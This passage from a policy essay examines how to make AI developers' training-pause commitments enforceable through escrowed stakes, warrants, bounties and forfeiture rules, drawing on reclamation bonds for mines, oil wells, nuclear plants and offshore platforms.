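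The formula applies to each owner's own shares, so it matters whose shares are at risk. Suppose the founders own 10 percent of A and control its board. The threat of losing 18 percent of their own shares is enough to deter them. Those shares are about 1.8 percent of the company, worth $20 billion, which is a tenth of the stake needed to deter all the owners. But the other shareholders would gain from a breach and lose nothing, so they would press the founders to breach or try to replace them. Founders' shares are a good stake only if the founders have secure voting control and care about the money.

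The founders should transfer the shares to an escrow agent and agree not to borrow against them or hedge their value. Forfeited shares must also go to someone outside the company. If A cancelled them, every remaining shareholder would own a larger part of A and would profit from the forfeiture as well as the breach.

Employees' shares are a worse choice. Most employees have no say in whether A pauses, and wage laws may protect shares they have already earned. Employees are also the most likely to know about a secret training run, and they would have a strong reason to keep quiet if exposing it cost them their savings. A pause can hurt them even without a forfeiture. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggests telling each new employee that the company plans to pause at some point and that their equity might then collapse in value. Paying them more in cash would reduce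 their incentive to oppose a pause.

To put all the owners at risk, A can promise to issue new shares to a beneficiary on breach. If A has 1 billion shares, issuing about 222 million more would give the beneficiary 18 percent of the company and reduce every existing owner's percentage. A promise to issue shares later is easy to obstruct, so A should grant a warrant when it signs. The warrant would let the beneficiary buy the shares at a fixed price, here almost nothing, once the expert has confirmed a breach. It should also cover any company to which A moves its business, and adjust if A issues more shares in the meantime. A listed company may need a shareholder vote before it grants a warrant this large. Using a warrant does not settle whether a court would enforce a forfeiture of shares.

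### Can a company bind itself at all?

A commenter on an online forum considered a much harsher commitment, in which an AI company would promise never to have the best model and to destroy itself if it did. The commenter thought this would probably fail legally because owners can usually find a way to do what they want, especially if the company matters to the economy or national security.

Some of the objections are strong when a company tries to bind itself without an outside party. If the promise is in the company's charter, the board and shareholders can change it together, and a judge would probably let them. If a nonprofit owns the company, it can decide not to enforce the promise. But a contract with an outside party survives a change to the charter, and that party can hold assets the company's board does not control. The outside party may still decide to release the company, so the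 objection about the nonprofit applies to anyone who has discretion over enforcement.

The commenter also expects the government to block the destruction of model weights or computer chips, particularly if creditors would go unpaid. This seems right, and is a good reason to lock a forbidden model away and transfer a stake instead of destroying anything. A related worry is that judges dislike companies that deliberately destroy shareholder value. A forfeiture moves value to someone else, and A's directors can show that they expected to comply and received something for the promise. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a forfeiture would still cost shareholders a great deal. Paying A's ordinary creditors on breach would not help either, because A could renegotiate the debt with them.

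The only scheme the commenter thought might work was to give a trusted outsider restricted shares, perhaps 90 percent of the company, that would become ordinary shares if the company raced ahead. If the chance of collection were 50 percent, a 90 percent forfeiture would deter a breach that raised A's value by up to about 82 percent. But the outsider would stand to gain billions if the company raced, and so might decide that racing was a good idea after all or make a deal with the board. This is the strongest of the objections, and the remedy is to have one party enforce the covenant and another receive the stake.

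The last difficulty is writing an unambiguous trigger that never goes off by mistake. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, has similarly said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A false alarm destroys the company in the forum version. In the specimen covenant it only starts a pause, which a retest can end early, and A loses its stake only if it then refuses to stop.

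### Who receives a forfeited stake

If B kept the whole stake, it would have a strong reason to watch A but an equally strong reason to bring false claims. Suppose a false claim has a 1 percent chance of success. With $22 billion at stake, that claim is worth $220 million on average, far more than a lawsuit costs. If B received only 1 percent of the stake, the same claim would be worth $2.2 million, which probably wouldn't cover the legal fees. A genuine claim with a 90 percent chance of success would still be worth $198 million.

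Most of the money should therefore go to a fund that neither A nor B controls, such as one that pays for safety research, although a payment to a third party may be harder to defend under the penalty rule. If the fund receives shares, it should sell them on a fixed schedule and never vote them, because otherwise it would profit from A's use of the forbidden model. A rival is a poor recipient because it already gains if a claim ties A up in court.

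The website Extinction Bounties proposes a law that sets enormous fines for prohibited AI development and gives the money to whoever first exposes a violation. Developers would have to insure against the fines, and the insurers would audit them closely to avoid paying. If an offender cannot pay, the penalty would be prison, which no private contract can impose. The idea comes from Hanson's fine-insured bounties, a plan for private enforcement of criminal law.

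The bounty is a useful addition to a pause covenant, because engineers know about forbidden training long before outsiders do. If it raised the chance of collection from 50 to 90 percent, the stake needed to deter a $20 billion gain would fall from $40 billion to about $22 billion. The insurance is much less useful, since insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and such cover would weaken the deterrent anyway.

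Extinction Bounties argues that bounty hunters would avoid false accusations because these take up resources without earning anything. That is too optimistic when the prize is so large that even a tiny chance of winning is worth having. The rewards software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws are a modest parallel. Sophos' *The unintended consequences of rewarding beg bounty hunters* describes how reports to TYPO3, an open-source web publishing system, rose from 5 a week to more than 10 to 15 a day after a tweet of thanks drew attention to its security team. Some people reported that the source code was available to download, which is true of all open-source software. Sending such a report takes almost no effort, so a refundable deposit for each claim would discourage many of the worst ones.

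*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* points out that offenders could turn themselves in and pay the fine to themselves. A could arrange for a friendly employee to report the breach first and hand back the reward. With a bounty of 1 percent, A would lose the other 99 percent, but the contract should still deny the bounty to A's affiliates and anyone who ordered the forbidden run.

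## Setting the amount: lessons from mine and well reclamation bonds

For decades, American regulators have required mining and drilling companies to put money at risk, and the results show several ways of getting the amount wrong. But those regulators estimate the cost of repairing the land, whereas B has to estimate what Developer A would gain by breaking its promise.

### How a reclamation bond works

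The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, for example by regrading and replanting it. A company must also post financial assurance, the general name for funds, bonds and guarantees that secure a future obligation. The amount must be enough to finish the work if the company does not, according to GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The process has five steps:

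1. The company submits a restoration plan with its permit application. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what the plan would cost if the agency had to get the work done itself, and sets the bond at that amount.
2. Before mining, the company posts a surety bond or collateral such as cash or a letter of credit. Some states also accept a self-bond.
3. Inspectors visit the mine regularly, and the regulator adjusts the bond if the mined area or the expected cost changes.
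4. The regulator releases the bond in stages. It can return up to 60 percent once the company has refilled and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest until the plants have survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.
5. If the company abandons the work, the regulator collects the bond and hires a contractor, or lets the surety finish the job. The company owes any shortfall, and the regulator returns any money left over.

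Regulators held about $10.2 billion in assurances for coal mines when GAO reviewed the system, according to Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018). That is less than half of A's $22 billion stake.

### Paying for a repair and deterring a breach

Suppose it costs $10 million to restore a mine. A company that walks away saves about that much, so a $10 million bond removes its reason for leaving and also pays for the work. The regulator's chance of collecting is close to 100 percent, because nobody can hide an abandoned pit and the regulator already has the bond. The restoration cost is therefore the right amount for both purposes, and a contractor can estimate it fairly well.

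A pause covenant has no equivalent of a reclamation cost on which to base the stake. The harm from forbidden training could be nothing or a catastrophe, and A's gain can't be worked out from either figure. Because no payment can undo the training, the stake has to work by deterring A. If A breaches anyway, the money can still fund safety research or compensate somebody.

This makes setting the amount too low more serious for a pause bond than for a mine bond. A mining regulator that holds only $5 million, half of what it needs, can still do half the reclamation. But if A posts half of what would deter it from breaking the pause, B may receive $11 billion and get no pause.

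Staged release is also harder to justify for a pause. As a company restores its mine, the cost of the remaining work falls, so the regulator can safely return part of the bond. But a developer halfway through a five-year covenant may be just as tempted to breach as it was on the first day, or more so if AI has become more valuable. B should therefore not release any of the stake merely because time has passed.

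The long wait before the last release is worth copying, however. Regulators wait because new plants may die several years after a site first looks restored, and it may also take years to discover a secret training run. If the escrow agent returned A's $22 billion the day the covenant expired, a run hidden in the covenant's final months would probably go unpunished. The agent could hold the stake for two more years, which would cost A about $2.6 billion at the rates assumed earlier.

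### Starting from the worst credible damage

A reclamation bond suits a familiar activity whose damage regulators can price. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed a bond for activities whose effects are uncertain. The company would deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might credibly cause. It would get money back, with part of the interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for repair and compensation.

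For example, a factory that wants to use a new chemical might have to deposit $50 million. If later research shows that the chemical could do at most $20 million of damage, the factory gets $30 million back. Under ordinary liability, the factory pays nothing until a victim proves harm. With a deposit, it pays first and gets money back only if it can produce evidence that the chemical is less harmful than assumed.

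Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, describes how a company has little private reason to look for the future harms of an activity nobody has tried before. In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings points out that there is also no record from which to calculate the odds of harm, so research done before the activity starts is the only source of information.

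The sizing rule would not work for a frontier developer. If the worst credible disaster cost $16 trillion, the estimate for the coronavirus pandemic, the deposit would be 16 times A's value. A might be able to afford a deposit based on a smaller estimate, but that deposit would be too low if A's gain were larger than the harm the parties had in mind.

The refund rule is more promising if A earns refunds by making a breach easier to detect. If A installs tamper-resistant records of its computing, and the evaluators conclude that these raise the chance of collection as much as the bounty did in the earlier example, A gets back $18 billion of its $40 billion stake. At the rates assumed earlier, this saves A about $1.1 billion a year, which is a good reason to pay for monitoring it would otherwise resist. The evaluators' estimate would be partly guesswork, so the contract should list the measures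 that earn a refund and the amount for each.

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, tested the proposal against what economists already knew about bonds in employment. In theory, a worker could deposit money with an employer and lose it if caught shirking. They identified three obstacles, which they expected to affect environmental bonds too:

- Moral hazard, meaning here that the employer can profit by falsely accusing the worker and keeping the deposit. A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds has a similar temptation.
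- Liquidity, since many workers do not have the money to deposit, and many companies could not post a bond as large as the damage they might do.
- Legal restrictions on the agreements people may make, including limits on forfeiture.

All three apply to a pause covenant. Paying most of the stake to an independent fund reduces the first, but the second gets worse as the stake grows. The third depends largely on the courts.

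### Evidence from Texas

The best evidence that financial assurance changes behaviour comes from oil and gas. According to the American Economic Association, Texas passed a law in 2001 that required drillers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record. Before the law, a small company could pollute, go bankrupt and leave the bill to others, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

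Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects. Companies had to comply when they next renewed their operating licences, so the requirement reached similar companies at different times. This let him compare companies already covered with those not yet covered, and separate the law's effect from that of oil price changes, which affected both groups.

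The requirement drove some small operators out of the industry. Environmental outcomes among small companies improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower suggests it may have been doing more harm than good.

The Texas bonds were also modest. A company could cover up to 99 wells with a $50,000 bond, or as little as about $505 a well, which would pay for very little of the plugging. The law probably worked in large part because insurers refused the riskiest companies or charged them more. A pause covenant might get some of this benefit by adding a small surety bond to the cash. Sureties with $2 billion of their own money at risk, and no collateral from A, would have a strong reason to examine A's controls before signing.

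A pause covenant may not produce the same results, for several reasons. The Texas law was compulsory, whereas a developer can decline to sign a covenant. Texas had many small operators and plenty of larger ones ready to take over their wells, while only a handful of developers work on frontier AI. If one of them gave up its most advanced work because it could not afford a stake, the work might go to a rival with weaker safeguards. The Texas law also closed off a way for operators to avoid paying for damage, which is a different problem from deterring a solvent company that would gain more by breaking its covenant than it would have to pay.

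In a broader review, the economist James Boyd concluded that American assurance rules had significantly improved deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, despite flaws in their design.

### Bonds too small for their wells

The federal government made the mistake of setting a bond amount for oil and gas wells on federal land and leaving it unchanged. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the bonds held by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which oversees this drilling, averaged $2,122 a well in 2018. Restoring a well typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end. The bonds totaled $204 million, while restoring all 96,199 wells would have cost about $1.9 billion even at the low-end figure.

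About 84 percent of the bonds that GAO could match to wells were too small to restore those wells even at the lower cost, and fewer than 1 percent were large enough at the higher cost. Between July 2017 and April 2019, BLM identified 89 new orphaned wells, which are wells that the operator has not restored and whose bond cannot cover the restoration.

GAO points out that a small bond also gives a company little reason to restore its wells. An operator that spends $20,000 restoring a well to recover a $2,122 bond is almost $18,000 worse off than if it had abandoned the well. A solvent operator still owes the difference by law, so the bond matters most when the operator is close to bankruptcy.

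BLM had set the minimum bond amounts in 1951 and 1960 and never adjusted them for inflation. The minimums also did not rise with the number of wells a bond covered, which in one case was 6,654. GAO suggests that a bond that grew with each new well and shrank with each restored one would give operators a steady incentive to clean up.

BLM could have asked for more at any time, but 82 percent of the bonds were still at the minimum. In 2024 it raised the minimums and abolished nationwide bonds. In June 2026 it proposed to reverse the increase, in the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026):

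| Bond covers | Average number of wells in 2018 | Minimum before 2024 | Original minimum in 2018 dollars | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Minimum proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $10,000 | $66,279 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| One state | 49 | $25,000 | $197,782 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Whole country | 374 | $150,000 | $1,186,693 | Abolished | $150,000, if restored |

Even the 2024 minimum bond works out at $15,000 a well for an average lease, which is too little to cover a well that is cheap to restore. The proposed minimum would be $1,000 a well.

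BLM argues that large bonds tie up capital and that many small operators cannot get them at a reasonable price. It acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to restore wells, but says it can raise individual bonds after a review. Since GAO's study, it has tightened those reviews and now requires full bond coverage from operators with more than half of their wells idle. That may help, but there is good reason for doubt because BLM has left bonds at the minimum in the past.

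WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, a campaign page against the proposal, quotes BLM's estimate that operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, while the government and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3 million. On those figures the change is worthwhile, but they exclude the cost of pollution from wells that stay unplugged longer.

Comments closed on 24 August 2026, and BLM does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The 2024 amounts therefore remain law, although BLM has given operators until June 2027 to raise existing statewide bonds to the new minimum. The proposal would not change the rules for coal mines.

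New Mexico, by contrast, raised its minimum bond on state-owned land in September 2026, from between $10,000 and $25,000 to $150,000. This was the first increase in 40 years, as KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports. Industry groups dispute the land office's authority to do this, so on the day the rule took effect, the office asked a court to confirm it. A legislative committee has estimated that plugging 1,400 abandoned wells could cost the state $700 million to $1.6 billion. That is an average of at least $500,000 a well, more than three times the new minimum.

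### Keeping the stake in step with the temptation

A fixed stake could become inadequate for A much faster than BLM's minimums did, because a frontier developer's value can triple in a year or two. If A grew from $1 trillion to $3 trillion and its gain from a breach grew in proportion, from $20 billion to $60 billion, the stake would have to rise from about $22 billion to $67 billion. A cash stake therefore needs a formula for increasing it as A grows, unlike an equity stake, which adjusts automatically.

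The covenant could require A to keep the stake at 2.25 percent of A's market value, measured every quarter, and never below $22.5 billion. The floor matters because a fall in A's share price might make A more desperate without reducing what it could gain from a breach. Market value is only a rough guide to A's temptation to breach, but an automatic increase is much safer than letting B request one. B might be slow to ask, as BLM was, and A would contest every request.

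The formula also needs a consequence if A fails to pay. BLM can deny further leases to an operator that does not increase its bond. Similarly, the covenant could forbid A from starting or continuing a covered run until it has made up the shortfall. B would still have to watch for a forbidden run, but A could not keep training openly with an inadequate stake.

### Self-bonding and the coal bankruptcies

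Self-bonding avoids all of these costs because the company promises to pay without posting anything. Surface coal mining was the only activity covered in GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) that allowed it. The report also covered other mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power. The argument for self-bonding was that a large, profitable mining company would always be able to pay for its restoration work.

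Then demand for coal fell, and three of the largest American producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding* puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. Peabody alone had nearly $1.4 billion, according to HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up*.

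The regulators were in a weak position. The EHS Daily Advisor reports that federal officials told GAO it can be hard to make a struggling operator provide more money without driving it out of business. In a bankruptcy, a judge can decide which creditors get paid and how much. Wyoming agreed to accept a priority claim of up to $61 million in Alpha's bankruptcy, although Alpha had $411 million of self-bonds in the state.

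The cost of reclamation "nearly fell on taxpayer shoulders" (Wyoming Public Media, 2018), but Peabody and Arch reorganised, continued mining and replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds. If the companies had closed their mines and sold their remaining assets, the states would have had to compete with other creditors for the money.

GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) concluded that self-bonding had become riskier, partly because corporate finances had become harder to assess, and that companies could obtain safer forms of assurance at least as easily as before. But the 1977 law lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds, so GAO found that Congress would have to amend the law to remove the risk.

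A frontier developer that promised to pay $22 billion on breach but posted nothing would be self-bonding. It might look entirely safe when it signed, as the coal companies once did. But if investors lost confidence in AI, several developers could run short of money at once, and their promises to B would fail together. A developer in that position may also see a forbidden training run as its last chance to recover, so it would be least able to pay just when it was most tempted to breach. B therefore has to insist that A post the full stake while A can still easily afford it.

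## Keeping funds available for decades: nuclear plants and offshore platforms

A nuclear reactor or an oil platform earns money for decades, then leaves its owner with a large bill for dismantling it once the income has stopped. American regulators require nuclear operators to build up a fund that they cannot spend on anything else, but offshore they have mostly relied on oil companies being rich enough to pay when the time comes.

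The funds for operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026). GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) found that the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds for offshore wells and platforms that would cost $40 billion to $70 billion to remove.

The specimen covenant lasts only five years, but B has a similar problem. Developer A may be much poorer when it breaks the pause than it was when it signed, or may have moved its best models to another company.

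### How the nuclear rule sets the amount

The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, section 50.75 of its regulations, sets a minimum amount for each reactor. The minimum depends on the reactor's type and on its thermal power P, the heat it produces, in megawatts. In January 1986 dollars it is:

| Reactor type | P from 1,200 to 3,400 | P of 3,400 or more |
|---|---|---|
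| Pressurised water | $75 million + $8,800 × P | $105 million |
| Boiling water | $104 million + $9,000 × P | $135 million |

Each year the owner multiplies this figure by at least

0.65 × labour + 0.13 × energy + 0.22 × burial,

where each term is the current cost of that item divided by its 1986 cost. Labour and energy costs come from regional government statistics, and the NRC publishes the cost of burying radioactive waste.

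Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia is a pressurised water reactor with a thermal power above 3,400 megawatts, so its base amount is $105 million. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* gives the unit's minimum as $549.4 million, which implies a multiplier of 5.23. The multiplier would be about that large if, for example, labour and energy costs had each tripled and burial had become 13 times as expensive. The formula would then give 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.86 = 5.2, and a minimum of $546 million.

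Consumer prices roughly tripled over the same period, so Vogtle's minimum would be around $300 million if the NRC had adjusted only for ordinary inflation. The minimum can also fall. PolicyRisk's *NRC Hikes Price Tag on Nuclear Plant Waste Burial Cleanup Funds* forecasts lower minimums on average than in 2023, because two of the country's four burial sites have reduced their charges.

The formula is only a rough guide to the final cost. It covers the removal of radioactivity, but not spent fuel or the demolition of clean buildings. NRC staff say that it secures most of the money but does not represent the actual cost. An owner may instead use an estimate for its own site if it is no lower than the formula amount. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the site estimate for Unit 1 is $921 million, while the formula amount for the unit next to it is $550 million.

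### Who holds the money

Owners can choose among several methods or combine them:

- **Prepayment.** The owner deposits the whole amount before the plant starts running.
- **External sinking fund.** The owner pays in gradually over the plant's life. It may rely on this method alone only if it can recover the cost through regulated electricity rates or a charge that customers cannot avoid.
- **Surety bond, letter of credit or insurance.** The cover must renew automatically unless the issuer gives 90 days' notice. If the owner doesn't find a replacement within 30 days of that notice, the issuer must pay the full amount into a decommissioning trust before the cover expires.
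- **Guarantee.** The parent company, or in some cases the owner itself, promises to pay after passing a financial test.
- **Customer contracts.** Buyers of the electricity promise to pay for decommissioning even if the plant stops running.

Prepaid money and sinking funds must be kept in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside the owner's administrative control. A government agency or a regulated institution must hold the account in the United States. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors therefore have a much weaker claim on this money than on the owner's other property.

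The NRC is stricter with owners that cannot recover their costs through regulated rates. The trustees of their decommissioning funds may not buy securities issued by the owner or any other nuclear operator, and the owner may not choose the investments. This prevents a slump in the nuclear industry from shrinking the fund just as the owner gets into financial trouble. If A posts cash, the escrow agent should likewise avoid shares and bonds of AI developers and chip makers. If A posts its own shares instead, the stake grows with A's value but lacks this protection.

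A trustee generally has to give the NRC 30 working days' notice before paying anything out, and may go ahead if the NRC does not object. Once decommissioning has begun, most withdrawals need no further notice. These rules may be too lax even for reactors. The consulting firm Crowe, in an assessment for the NRC's inspector general, found that the NRC could improve by monitoring operators' use of the funds more closely and by having written procedures for doing so (American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025)). The escrow agent for a pause stake should need B's written consent before returning anything early, so that A cannot get its money back just because B missed a notice.

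### Finding and filling shortfalls

Reactor owners report to the NRC every two years on how much they have saved, how much they still have to collect and what growth they assume. They report every year during a merger or in the five years before closure. If the NRC finds a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due, through contributions, investment growth or a parent guarantee.

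In February 2026, NRC staff reported finding no shortfall in decommissioning funds at any of the 94 operating reactors. The owners of 23 closed reactors held about $11.5 billion and had shown that they could finish the work.

This is a very good record, but it depends partly on how the NRC counts. The fund for Beaver Valley's Unit 1 should reach only $415 million by the time the reactor closes, less than half the $921 million estimate. The NRC accepts this because an owner has up to 60 years to finish decommissioning, and the fund keeps earning in the meantime. At a return of 2 percent a year above inflation, $415 million would take about 40 years to grow to $921 million if the owner spent none of it.

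A new reactor can have very little money set aside for decommissioning. Vogtle's Unit 4 had $24.3 million at the end of 2024, about 4 percent of its minimum, because its owners have until 2063 to build up the rest. If it closed next year, they would have to find over $500 million elsewhere. According to an NRC table of closed reactors, some nuclear owners can do so by charging electricity customers more.

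A pause stake cannot depend on future growth in this way. The specimen covenant gives A 48 hours to stop after a trigger report, and B has no captive customers to bill if the stake is too small. The nuclear system's independent trustee and formula are worth copying, but A should have to post the full stake on the first day. Two years is far too long to correct a shortfall, since A could complete four six-month training runs in that time.

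### The gap offshore

Companies that drill in federal waters, nearly all of them in the Gulf of Mexico, must plug their wells, remove their platforms and clear the seabed, generally within a year after the lease ends. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) requires a basic bond from leaseholders and can demand supplemental financial assurance if it doubts a leaseholder will be able to pay. But for years its procedures let it waive the supplement if at least one company on the lease passed a test of financial strength.

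The $3.5 billion that BOEM held in June 2023 covered less than 9 percent of expected costs. In 2015, GAO had found that financial assurance covered less than 8 percent. Most operators will presumably pay for their own work, so taxpayers will probably lose less than the uncovered amount, which is at least $36.5 billion. However, GAO reported that 37 offshore operators had filed for bankruptcy since 2009, and that over 75 percent of the Gulf's idle and end-of-lease wells and platforms were past their removal deadlines.

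The government's main protection is that sellers of a lease remain liable after the sale. Everyone who holds or has held a share in a lease is jointly and severally liable, so the government can require any one of them to do all of the decommissioning. A former owner remains liable for whatever was on the lease at the time of the sale, but not for anything the buyer adds.

Suppose company X installs a platform that will cost $30 million to remove, then sells the lease to company Y. Y drills wells that will cost $20 million to plug, and goes bankrupt. The government can order X to remove the platform, but for the wells it has only Y's bonds and whatever it can recover in the bankruptcy.

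### Fieldwood, Apache and the sureties

The bankruptcies of Fieldwood Energy, one of the biggest operators in the Gulf, tested this system on a large scale. Fieldwood had bought the shallow-water business of Apache, a larger oil company, in 2013. It went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, leaving doubt about who would pay billions of dollars in decommissioning costs. Under a settlement with the government, former owners, co-owners and a company created in the reorganisation were to meet many of those liabilities. But GAO found that the bankruptcies also left orphaned wells that the bonds did not fully cover, and the public may have to pay for these.

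Apache had foreseen that it might have to pay Fieldwood's bill, so it had obtained letters of credit and surety bonds as security. According to Apache's reports to investors, the reorganisation put its old properties into a separate company, GOM Shelf, which told the government in 2022 that it could not pay for all the work it owed. The government then ordered Apache and other former owners to do that work.

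In 2023, when Apache tried to collect on the bonds and letters of credit it held as security, four insurers sued in Texas to stop it, claiming they no longer owed anything. The court denied a temporary injunction. Apache drew the full amount of the letters of credit, but the insurers refused to pay on the bonds, and the litigation continued.

The liability of former owners protected taxpayers here because the orders went to a solvent company. It had also given Apache a strong reason to demand security from its buyer, which BOEM might not have done. After the default, the letters of credit produced cash, while the bonds led to a lawsuit. B should therefore be wary of any bond that lets the surety dispute a claim before paying it.

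### W&T Offshore and demands for collateral

A surety can also demand collateral when nobody has defaulted. The agreement a company signs to get a bond often allows this if the surety later becomes worried about the risk. In late 2024, several sureties went to court to demand collateral from W&T Offshore, a smaller Gulf producer. W&T replied that it had paid its premiums and that nobody had ever claimed on the bonds, and it accused the sureties of colluding. In 2025, two of them settled. They dropped their demands and agreed not to seek collateral or raise premiums before the end of 2026.

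If A covers $2 billion of its stake with uncollateralized bonds, the sureties could make a similar demand, most likely when A is already short of cash. The bonds should therefore state that the sureties cannot cancel them during the covenant, and that any dispute over collateral does not affect what the sureties owe B.

### The 2024 rule and its proposed reversal

BOEM tried to close the offshore gap with a new rule in April 2024, and proposed to reverse much of it two years later, in BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). The main differences are:

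| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating that exempts a leaseholder | BBB− or better | BB− or better |
| Former owners | Their finances do not count | A former owner rated BB− or better exempts the current one |
| Oil and gas reserves | Exempt if worth three times the decommissioning cost | Same |
| Size of the supplement | An amount with a 70 percent chance of covering the cost | An amount with a 50 percent chance |
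| Suspending a demand during an appeal | Leaseholder must post a bond for the full amount | No bond |

BOEM expected the 2024 rule to produce $6.9 billion in new financial assurance over a three-year phase-in. Industry groups and several states sued before it took effect. In April 2025 the court put the case on hold at both sides' request so that the government could reconsider the rule. According to the 2026 proposal, BOEM had not yet made companies provide the supplemental assurance the rule called for.

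Comments on the proposal closed on 15 May 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. In July the Interior Department merged BOEM into a new Marine Minerals Administration but left existing regulations in force (Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*). No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the 2024 rule is still the law, although it has done little so far to close the gap.

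BOEM argues that the 2024 rule was wrong to ignore the protection former owners provide, and that its proposal would leave companies more capital for drilling. The Independent Petroleum Association of America said independent producers would have paid most of the cost of the 2024 rule, as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

BOEM's argument is reasonable if the only aim is to protect taxpayers. It reports that recent losses from bankruptcies have grown because of properties with no former owner to call on. But a current operator with a rich predecessor would post no supplement, so it would have less to lose by walking away. This objection is decisive for a pause, because a guarantee from a wealthy third party might get B paid but would deter A only if the guarantor could recover the money from A or had some control over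 what A did.

The proposed change in the estimates would also be more harmful for a pause stake than for a platform. Across thousands of wells, some will cost more than estimated and others less, so the errors partly cancel out. B has to deter a single developer, so there would be no other errors to offset a mistake in setting it.

Suppose B thinks that A's gain from a breach is equally likely to be any amount between $10 billion and $30 billion. With a 90 percent chance of collection, a $22 billion stake would deter a breach that gains A up to about $20 billion, so it has only an even chance of working. To be 90 percent sure of deterring A, B must cover a gain of $28 billion, which takes a stake of about $31 billion.

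### Why credit ratings are a poor substitute

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to pay its debts. BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, and BB− is three steps below it. Exempting highly rated companies is cheap and usually harmless, since few of them default within the next year. BOEM prefers ratings to its older tests partly because ratings reflect expected income as well as past accounts.

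The exemption fails when a whole industry gets into financial trouble. When oil prices fall, many operators may lose the ratings that exempt them at about the same time. BOEM must then demand bonds from companies that are short of cash, while sureties are asking for more collateral or turning customers away. Regulators had the same problem with self-bonded coal companies.

Another flaw of ratings in a pause covenant is that they measure A's ability to pay but not its temptation to carry on, which depends on how much it would gain. If breaking the pause made A $20 billion richer, its rating might even improve. A developer with an excellent rating and nothing in escrow would also still control all the money it was supposed to lose for breaking the pause.

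If A refuses to sign without an exemption, B could at least have the covenant forbid all covered runs from the moment A loses the agreed rating until it has posted the full stake. A company in financial trouble can stop training even if it cannot raise $22 billion. But B would have nothing in escrow if A ignored the ban.

### Moving the models to another company

BOEM officials told GAO that an offshore operator they had disqualified could qualify again under a new name, because the rules gave them no power to refuse. An AI developer could try something similar by moving its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to a company that never signed the covenant.

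Ordinary company law does not reliably prevent this. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets generally does not take on its debts and promises unless it agrees to, or the deal amounts to a merger, a continuation of the same business or a fraud. Texas law also lets a company split into several and divide its assets and liabilities among them, as Fieldwood did in its reorganisation. A could likewise put its models in one company and its obligations to B in another.

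The specimen covenant already covers training by A's affiliates and contractors. A transfer to a company that A does not control is harder to cover. Suppose A sells a model to company N during a pause, and N resumes training it the next day. Under the offshore rule for former owners, A would be responsible for the model as it was when sold, but not for what N did to it afterwards. That limit makes sense for a platform, but with a model the danger comes from the later training.

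The covenant should therefore make A's stake forfeitable if N carries out a covered run with A's model during the pause. A would reasonably object that it cannot supervise N forever, so B could agree to stop holding A responsible for N's conduct once N has signed the same covenant and posted an adequate stake of its own. A would stay bound for its own models. BOEM proposed a similar safeguard in 2023, when it sought the power to block a lease transfer until the new operator had met its financial assurance demands.

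Unlike a platform, weights can be copied, so A can sell a copy and keep the original. A licence should therefore count as a transfer. Publishing the weights should too, because anyone could then continue the training and there would be no buyer to sign a covenant. If the weights are stolen, A should forfeit its stake only if it deliberately let the thief in.

Staff are harder to deal with because A does not own them. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a covenant between A and B cannot change that. Companies can also move a business by hiring its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including two of its three founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection carried on as a separate company.

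A's owners could try to escape a pause by funding a new company and letting the engineers resign and join it, so that the covenant bound only what remained of A. The covenant can make this much harder by treating a company as an affiliate if A or its controlling owners give it money, computing power or a model. That would not cover engineers who left on their own for an unrelated rival, taking a great deal of knowledge with them. But the founders could personally agree to lose their escrowed shares if they joined or financed a company that continued A's forbidden work.

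## Attaching the pause to public money: CHIPS Act clawbacks and other subsidies

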